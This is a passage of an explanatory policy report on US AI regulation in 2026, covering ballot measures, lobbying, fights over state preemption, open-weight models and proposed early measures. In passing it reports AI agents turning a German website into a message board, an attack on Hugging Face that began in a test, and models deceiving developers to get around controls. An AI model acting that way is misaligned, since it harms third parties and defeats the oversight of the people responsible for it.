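American voters have already stopped some of this growth. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). CNBC counted measures in ten states, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The result seems consistent with Olson's theory, even though a few rich companies faced thousands of residents, because a data center's burdens fall heavily on the people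 who live near it and give them a good reason to organize.

The votes are strong evidence that companies can't build wherever they like, but weaker evidence that people can control AI, because the opponents mostly objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A company that loses in one town can try another, and the models will behave the same wherever it builds. The measures may still slow AI down if enough towns adopt them.

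### Money and influence

AI political spending achieved little in the 2026 midterm elections. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, but the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

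The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). More than $21 million of that went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too.

After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and observers told Sledge that the donors had realized how unpopular AI had become. The most the industry spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was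 clearly not working.

These results don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because it may have been a bad year for Republicans in general. Democrats won control of the House, and most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, including those on the side of stronger safeguards.

The industry could also spend far more. Nvidia's profit in its latest quarter was $65.3 billion. That is about $90 million every three hours, more than the AI super PACs spent on all 68 seats. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a forecast that AI spending in the 2028 election will dwarf what the networks spent in the midterms.

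By 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025). About 70% of new PhDs in AI now go to industry, compared with about 20% two decades ago. Public funders therefore lack the influence over AI that they had over recombinant DNA research. Chesterman also writes that when governments have used antitrust and intellectual property law against technology companies, the companies' lawyers have far outmatched theirs.

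Even companies that ask for regulation try to shape it in their favor. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the leading House bill and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

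### The fight over state laws

Republicans in Congress and the White House tested the companies' political strength more directly when they tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws to a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. Leicht, writing the next day, thought the fight had been much closer than that. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who opposed the ban, had agreed to a five-year version two days before the vote, but then changed her mind. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again in November. That attempt also failed.

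President Donald Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains, so the administration had to work through lawsuits and funding.

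Many states ignored the warning. By June 2026 they were increasingly regulating AI, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported. California's law on the largest AI developers had taken effect in January, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws.

Colorado, however, weakened its AI law while it was being challenged in court. The 2024 law would have required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department joined the case, the first time the federal government had tried to overturn a state AI law. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that mainly requires companies to tell people about such decisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group,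 said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may not have been decisive, because companies had criticized the original law from the start and the state had already delayed it. But this kind of pressure can evidently weaken a law without a victory in court.

The administration kept challenging state AI laws over the summer. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's when they conflict. In August the Justice Department supported another xAI lawsuit, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported.

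Congress was moving the other way. In June Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed overriding some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media urged the Senate to preserve states' right to go further than federal law, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

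In November Trahan revised her bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. By December 4 none of the three main bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, and no court has settled how much the administration can do without Congress. Democrats take control of the House in January, so a bill to override strong state laws will be even harder to pass.

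### What changed in the fall of 2026

In mid-September 2026, the federal government seemed unlikely to restrict AI companies at all. On September 14, Trump called fears that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little agreement among lawmakers. House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

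Two weeks later the White House announced an accord with six AI companies that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

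On December 3, the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadlines for board reviews and control standards fall in January, and that the companies involved are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

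That was quick by the standards of leaded gasoline, but the accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, much as the makers of leaded gasoline paid for most of the research on its safety. Whether this matters will depend on how free the auditors are to publish unfavorable findings.

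Trump's position is still unclear. According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

States can also act through the courts without waiting for new laws. On November 16 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If California wins, AI companies can expect to pay for some of the harm their systems do, which would give them a reason to prevent it. But the case has just begun, and Chesterman's point about outgunned government lawyers may apply to it.

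Congress has become more hostile too. In early December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings about chips diverted to China. Even the company that profits most from AI can't count on lawmakers' support. But the hearings were about national security, and some politicians who want to keep chips from China also want American companies to build AI faster.

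### Rival companies and rival countries

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its competitors. Companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration suspects that they want to protect themselves from new rivals. That suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could protect the companies' profits as well as the public.

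Countries face a similar problem and have no common government to solve it. Chesterman observes that countries outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. Governments also push one another toward looser rules. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* partly attributes the EU's decision to revise its AI Act to heavy pressure from the Trump administration.

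People disagree about how much the United States would risk by slowing down, partly because China is behind in computing capacity but close in the quality of its models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. That suggests the United States could slow down somewhat and stay ahead. But Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, which trail the leading American models by only months, so a long American pause could give up most of the lead.

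American influence over Chinese AI may also be shrinking. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that chips from Huawei, another Chinese company, already handled substantial traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. The more China can rely on its own chips, the less the United States can achieve by refusing to sell it Nvidia's.

Change is possible even among rivals. The Montreal Protocol worked among governments that competed in trade, partly because any government could check the ozone measurements. An agreement on AI would be harder to check. A large data center is hard to hide, but nobody can see from the outside which model it is training.

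### Copies that nobody can recall

On November 4, 2026, Moonshot published the weights (the parameters learned in training) of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. By December 3, the model led the open-weight models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone with a copy can run it without Moonshot's knowledge, train it further to remove its safeguards and pass it on. If it later turns out that the model makes a new kind of cyberattack easy, Moonshot can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch.

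Most technologies become entrenched gradually, but an open-weight model reaches E, the date after which change is difficult, on the day it is published, even if hardly anyone has used it yet. K, the date when people know enough to act, therefore has to come before release, so nearly all the useful evidence must come from testing. Option value also matters more here than for a model kept on the developer's own computers, because a developer that delays publication can still publish later but can't take a model back after publishing it.

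Open weights give individual users more flexibility. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that the supplier will withdraw it, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Releasing a model's weights can therefore make each user's choice easier to reverse, even though it makes society's choice permanent.

People can still limit the damage from a published model by other means. The largest models need expensive servers, so most users depend on hosting companies, which governments can regulate. Software companies can also fix the flaws that a model might exploit, which makes old copies of the model less dangerous. These remedies work better against hacking than against threats such as instructions for making a poison, because the human body can't be updated to remove its vulnerabilities.

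Governments can also still influence future releases, but China, where the best of these models come from, doesn't seem eager to stop such releases. The export controls it proposed in October 2026 would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

### Does AI show Collingridge's four signs?

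AI's data centers show all four of Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology. Its models show some, and its products show hardly any.

| Sign | Data centers | Frontier models | AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead time | Yes, often years, partly because of waits for grid connections | No, usually months | No, often weeks |
| Large units | Yes, a gigawatt or more at the largest sites | Yes, because one training run is very expensive | No |
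| High share of capital | Yes, mostly chips | Mostly, through the chips used for training | No |
| Specialized infrastructure | Yes, such as cooling, chips and power lines | Yes, but another model can use the same data centers | Little, apart from access to a model |

By this test, data centers resemble the large power plants that Collingridge warned about, though their owners can build them faster than a dam or a reactor and put them to more uses. AI products pass the test, but cars would also have passed it in 1908, before they became entrenched. AI products could become entrenched too if schools stop teaching certain skills and employers redesign jobs around AI. Those changes would be hard to reverse even if every data center could switch to a safer model overnight.

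Products and data centers are entrenched mainly for economic reasons. If a country decided to halve its use of AI within a year, expensive chips would sit idle and businesses would have to rebuild skills they had let lapse, so the change would be costly even if no one lobbied against it. The country could reduce the cost by instead limiting new data centers and letting old chips wear out, but that would take several years.

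The obstacles to safer models look mostly political. A rule requiring outside testing before release would raise developers' costs and might delay some useful products. But data centers would stay in use, and most customers could keep the products they already have. If such a rule would do more good than harm and still isn't adopted, the likely reasons are opposition from companies and fear of foreign rivals. Companies might reply that a delay of a few months is very expensive when the technology improves this fast, and for some models they may be right.

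The companies appear less able to block such rules than Collingridge might have expected of such a rich industry. But most of their clear defeats so far came when opponents stopped something new, such as a ban on state laws or a data center. A binding federal rule on existing models would have to get through both houses of Congress and past a president who says he opposes robust regulation. The companies may still be strong enough to block such a rule, even though they failed to get the law they wanted.

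## What early measures are proposed for AI?

Proposals for acting early on AI range from making companies publish more about their models to banning them from building some models. The milder measures require little knowledge and do little harm if the fear behind them proves wrong, but they mostly help society act later. The stronger ones can prevent harm directly, but they delay useful products without any benefit if the danger isn't real.

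An invented benefits office can show what each measure would involve. The office reviews 10,000 claims a month to check whether people still qualify, and it stops payment on about 1,000. It plans to let AI agents read the files, request missing records and stop payments by themselves. That would let it cut its caseworkers from 100 to 40 and save £2.4m a year in salaries. Its managers fear that the agents will cut off people who still qualify. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a much simpler computer system accuse people of fraud. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations that no employee had checked, it found 93% were wrong.

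### Making companies share what they know

Outsiders can't see most of what AI companies learn about their own models, so the easiest early measure is to require the companies to disclose it. This eases the information problem when companies are withholding what they know, but not when they don't know either.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must:

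- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger;
- regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally;
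- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and not punish those who do.

The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act is due to impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. Their original version would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but the final law has no such ban. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators shifted from liability to transparency partly because of the fight over SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's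 governor vetoed in 2024.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report (Ziosi et al., 2026), presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to manage their own risks but requires them to show their evidence and lets officials check it. To justify this, legislators need to know only that a serious harm is plausible. If they are wrong, large companies will have wasted some staff time and given up some secrecy.

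These low costs help explain the wide support for such laws. The American Enterprise Institute usually favors free markets, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

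A company can disclose everything and still release a dangerous model, and executives may prefer to keep bad news to themselves. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew for weeks that the company's agents had turned a German website into a message board, but kept quiet. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety first.

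The laws may also not cover some near misses. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as an injury. They also cover cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but SB 53 exempts tests designed to provoke that behavior. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so a company might argue that it didn't have to report a similar attack.

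Ziosi and her co-authors reply that SB 53 is only a first step. They want California to make sure it hears about enough serious incidents and to improve its ability to evaluate models. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the state passed two laws in September 2026 to certify independent evaluators and register AI auditors. But qualified people may be scarce. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

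The benefits office could have caseworkers recheck 100 of the 1,000 stopped payments each month. At two hours each, that takes slightly more than one full-time employee. If 5% of the stops are wrong, the sample will almost certainly contain at least one mistake. But suppose the agents make mistakes only with people who have irregular earnings, who account for 2% of the stops, and get half of those cases wrong. Then 1% of all stops are wrong, and the sample has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no mistakes. The office could find the problem reliably only if it already suspected which group to check.

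### Commitments made in advance

A company can promise to add certain safeguards to a model, or hold it back, if it proves able to do something dangerous. This is easier to promise before the model exists, because nobody yet has customers or revenue to lose. Such commitments therefore address the power problem. A company can make them without knowing whether or when the danger will arrive, but it must have thought of the danger and have a test for it. If the danger never arrives, the company has only had to run the tests.

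Anthropic adopted the first well-known policy of this kind in September 2023. A model reaches one of the policy's thresholds if it could substantially help someone with a basic technical background make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic must then protect the model better against theft and misuse. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

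Companies have kept some of these commitments and loosened others. Anthropic, like other developers, added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, starting with Claude Opus 4 in May. But shortly before, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by some sophisticated insiders. OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 that lets it relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping while others continued would not make anyone safer.

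That argument may be correct, but it means a company's promise is weakest when competition is fiercest. The company also chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but they can change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies, rather than AI companies, define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level would come with required safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Because the rules would bind every company, none could use the excuse that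 its rivals aren't following them. But nobody can yet measure an AI model's danger as reliably as biologists can estimate how a particular virus spreads.

Xavier recommends similar commitments for public bodies, with triggers that automatically add human review or suspend a system. The benefits office might promise that if caseworkers find more than three mistakes in a monthly sample of 100 stopped payments, the agents will be able to recommend stops but not make them until the office finds the cause. If 5% of stops are wrong, this rule has about a 75% chance of taking effect in the first month. If only 2% are wrong, which the office considers tolerable, there is about a 14% chance of a false alarm each month and more than an 80% chance of at least one in a year. The office can accept false alarms that lead to a few weeks of extra checking, but not ones that require it to shut the agents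 down.

### Rules that expect to change

In The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser (2026) argue that people can change a rule when they understand the technology better. The choice between acting too early and waiting too long seems to assume that governments get only one chance, which Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser call a fallacy. In the early days of steam trains, they write, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to expect such mistakes, collect evidence about them and keep adjusting. They reject waiting for certainty, because doing nothing also shapes how a technology develops.

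Revisable rules let a government try again, but the second try may be harder than the first. A regulator who discovered the danger from boilers could rewrite the safety rules, but would still have to deal with every unsafe engine that railways had already bought. With an open-weight model, a better rule may come too late to matter. Revisable rules therefore help with the information problem, but they help with the power problem only if the first version slows entrenchment or keeps the technology easy to change.

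The simplest way to make a rule revisable is to set a date for reviewing it. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. These reviews could matter soon, because the law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and Xavier warns that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

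Congress could also plan a second law when it writes the first. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing program to give Congress data for later rules. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. The options include standards, licensing, a new agency and, in the case of superintelligence, nationalization.

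Expiry clauses force legislators to decide whether to renew a law, though not necessarily with care. Congress let its 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse after ten years, but repeatedly renewed surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act. If legislators are deadlocked, an expiry clause favors whoever prefers no rule. Delegated powers avoid the deadlock by letting an agency change the details without a new law. They have carried more legal risk in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Trial schemes are smaller measures, such as Utah's, which since 2024 has let companies test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules while officials monitor the results.

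Many people who disagree about how strict AI rules should be want them to be revisable. Representative Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act, one of the strictest bills in Congress, as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes private verification of AI, says that writing perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work, according to Capitol Releases. If the fear behind a rule proves wrong, the government can repeal it, but companies can't recover what they have already spent complying with it.

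The people with the most at stake in a rule may control how it is revised. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that legislators find it hard to agree on a rule and are reluctant to reopen it. When they do reopen one, companies can push to weaken it, as happened to Colorado's law before it took effect. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971, with reasoning much like Olson's, that regulation often serves the companies it covers. Legislators can reduce this danger by stating in advance what evidence would justify tightening or loosening a rule, and keeping the rule in force until someone produces that evidence.

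In the benefits office, the AI agents' authority to stop payments could expire after a year unless the local council renews it after reading a published count of mistakes and successful appeals. Here the expiry clause favors caution, because if the council did nothing, the office would go back to using caseworkers. This works only if the office still has enough caseworkers.

### Keeping a way out

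Collingridge's remedy, keeping decisions corrigible, addresses the power problem. People can start applying it without forecasting the harm, but they need to know what depends on the technology and how soon they would need a replacement.

Developers can release a model in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, publishing three smaller versions before the full one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls unprecedented. Anthropic first gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before others could exploit them. If fears about a model prove wrong, staged release still delays customers' access by a few months. It is less useful against harms that appear only when millions of people use a model, and a rival may release something similar before the stages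 are complete.

Businesses and public agencies can also prepare to do without a model. Xavier advises public bodies to classify each use of AI partly by whether they can reverse its errors, and to review their dependence on suppliers every three or six months. Some politicians want a way to turn off models. Hashim and Irwin report that in October Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". But officials will hesitate to use such a switch if hospitals can't work without the model.

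An unused backup looks like waste, so managers are likely to cut it after a few years without a failure. Paying for a backup also puts careful organizations at a disadvantage against competitors that don't have one. Regular drills help by keeping people in practice and showing whether the backup works. A regulator could also require backups for essential services, as governments already do with emergency generators in hospitals.

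Caution about open weights is more controversial. Delaying publication keeps the weights from researchers who need them to study a model, and it makes everyone else more dependent on a few companies. In 2024 the US Commerce Department concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open-weight models, but that the government should monitor them and be ready to act. This approach makes sense only if officials can spot a dangerous model before its developer publishes it.

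For the benefits office, a way out means a contract that lets it leave at three months' notice and take its records in a format that other suppliers can use. It also means keeping, say, 20 more caseworkers than the office needs while the agents are running, which would cost £800,000 a year, a third of the expected saving. With 60 caseworkers instead of 100, the office could not handle every review by hand, but it could handle the urgent ones while it looked for another supplier. It could test this by turning the agents off for one week every few months.

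### Power to block or slow development

The strictest proposals would let the government stop a company from releasing or building a model. They address the power problem because the government could act before anyone depends on the model. To block a model, officials would need either strong evidence of danger or a willingness to act without it.

Hashim and colleagues describe three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

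| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a model | Government can block it | Company needs approval first | Model must meet federal standards, and government can block it |
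| Direct limits on pace | No | No | Regulator can require them |

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. In June, the president asked developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

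SAFE AI is the strictest of the three proposals. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how many resources go into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Maloy is a Republican, so SAFE AI is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

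An earlier version of FRONTIER shows how a strong federal law could also close off options. The bill that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July would have let the government suspend a model, but it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Bullock had called the June draft it was based on the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. If Congress makes a bad rule and stops states from trying others, the country learns less and has fewer alternatives. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

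In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) recommends placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies. He argues for acting early by pointing to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

A power to block AI models depends on who can judge a model well and quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the release requirement in a similar proposal would have real force only if the federal AI testing center had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. SAFE AI would use government testers, but most of its measures would start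 only after 18 months, and developers may replace their best models several times before then. The bill's emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

The legal threshold for blocking a model matters as much as who tests it. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. SB 53 uses similar figures to decide which risks companies must assess. They are less suitable for deciding when to block a model, because officials can rarely prove that a new danger is imminent.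 After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Other people want to slow or stop development without waiting for a dangerous model. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

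Some companies began to slow down voluntarily that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems. Lau and colleagues report that Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, while Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without promising the same. On September 25 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, but GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November. Meanwhile, four subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors.

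If the fear proves wrong, a pause would do the most harm of these measures, because it would delay the medicines and other benefits of better models. It could also fail if the fear is right, since companies in other countries may keep developing AI. Supporters can reply that governments could make a pause temporary and conditional on rivals joining it. A pause would also need a research plan, because the value of keeping options open depends on what people learn in the meantime.

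None of the federal bills would do much to limit how the benefits office uses AI. Families can lose their homes when payments are wrongly stopped, but this harm doesn't resemble the cyberattacks and biological weapons that the bills address. The limits would have to come from a benefits ministry or a state law on automated decisions.

Suppose the ministry allows the agents to handle only 10% of reviews for the first six months. The office loses about £1.08m in savings. If 5% of the agents' decisions to stop a payment would have been wrong, the cap prevents 270 wrongful stops, at a cost of £4,000 each. The ministry could instead let the agents do everything except stop a payment, and have a caseworker confirm each stop. At two hours per case, this takes 12 or 13 caseworkers and costs £250,000 over six months. If the caseworkers catch every mistake, they prevent 300 wrongful stops, at about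 £830 each. They also stay in practice in case the office has to turn the agents off. Blocking one power is much cheaper here than slowing the whole system, but the ministry can do it only because it knows which power is dangerous.

| Measure | Half of the dilemma | What people must know first | Cost if the fear is wrong | Some supporters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and outside testing | Information | That a serious harm is plausible | Staff time and lost secrecy | American Enterprise Institute, Anthropic | Doesn't stop a dangerous release |
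| Commitments in advance | Mostly power | Which ability is dangerous and how to test for it | Tests and false alarms | AI companies, Xavier | Companies can change their promises |
| Revisable rules | Information, and sometimes power | Enough to write a first version | Compliance costs that companies can't recover | Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, Fathom | Companies may weaken the rules at each review |
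| Keeping a way out | Power | What depends on AI and how soon it needs a replacement | Spare staff and delayed releases | Xavier, Guthrie (for a kill switch) | Managers cut unused backups |
| Blocking or slowing | Power | Strong evidence, unless people accept acting without it | Delayed benefits, possibly very large | Schiff, Jacobs, Sanders | Needs expert officials and cooperation from rivals |

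## What is the case for waiting and responding instead?

People who would rather wait usually accept the information problem. They argue that if nobody can foresee what a new technology will do, nobody can write good rules for it either, and a bad rule may be as hard to remove as a bad technology. They also tend to think societies correct established technologies better than Collingridge feared. Few of them want governments to do nothing in the meantime.

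### Freedom by default

Adam Thierer suspects many writers of using the Collingridge dilemma to argue for precaution. In his 2018 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he adds that they rarely explain what the early controls would be. He expects people to adapt to new technologies and "muddle through", as they have before. The phrase recalls Lindblom, who also influenced Collingridge. Thierer and Collingridge both trust trial and error more than forecasts, but Collingridge thought societies had to give something up in advance to be able to correct their mistakes.

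Thierer now works at the R Street Institute, a think tank that wants governments to treat AI products as innocent until proven guilty. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would make an exception for a technology that poses a concrete, near-term threat. Otherwise, he thinks people should be free to experiment and narrow laws should deal with abuses.

Thierer's (2025) main evidence is the internet. He told a House subcommittee that the United States leads almost every part of computing because Congress left digital technology largely unregulated in the 1990s, while Europe regulated first and fell behind. American companies also had a huge home market, plenty of venture capital and decades of military research to build on, so it's hard to say how much the policy contributed.

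In 2025 a draft report for California's governor suggested that people had missed a chance in the 1970s to make the internet secure. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, replies that in 1975 there was no internet protocol and there were hardly any personal computers, so officials would have guessed wrong about most of the problems. Governments later backed an official set of networking standards, called OSI, but it lost to standards that internet engineers already had working. The group thinks anticipation is useful for three or four years ahead at most. It also accepts that choices people make in ignorance constrain better-informed people later, which is the power problem. For example, engineers are still patching security weaknesses that date from the internet's early design.

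Thierer would still take some early steps. He wants Congress to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI testing center oversee the safety of frontier models, with more money and authority if necessary. States could punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws but could not regulate frontier models. Federal oversight is a larger exception than "innocent until proven guilty" suggests, because the agency would examine models that had not yet hurt anyone.

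### Slow spread and strong defenses

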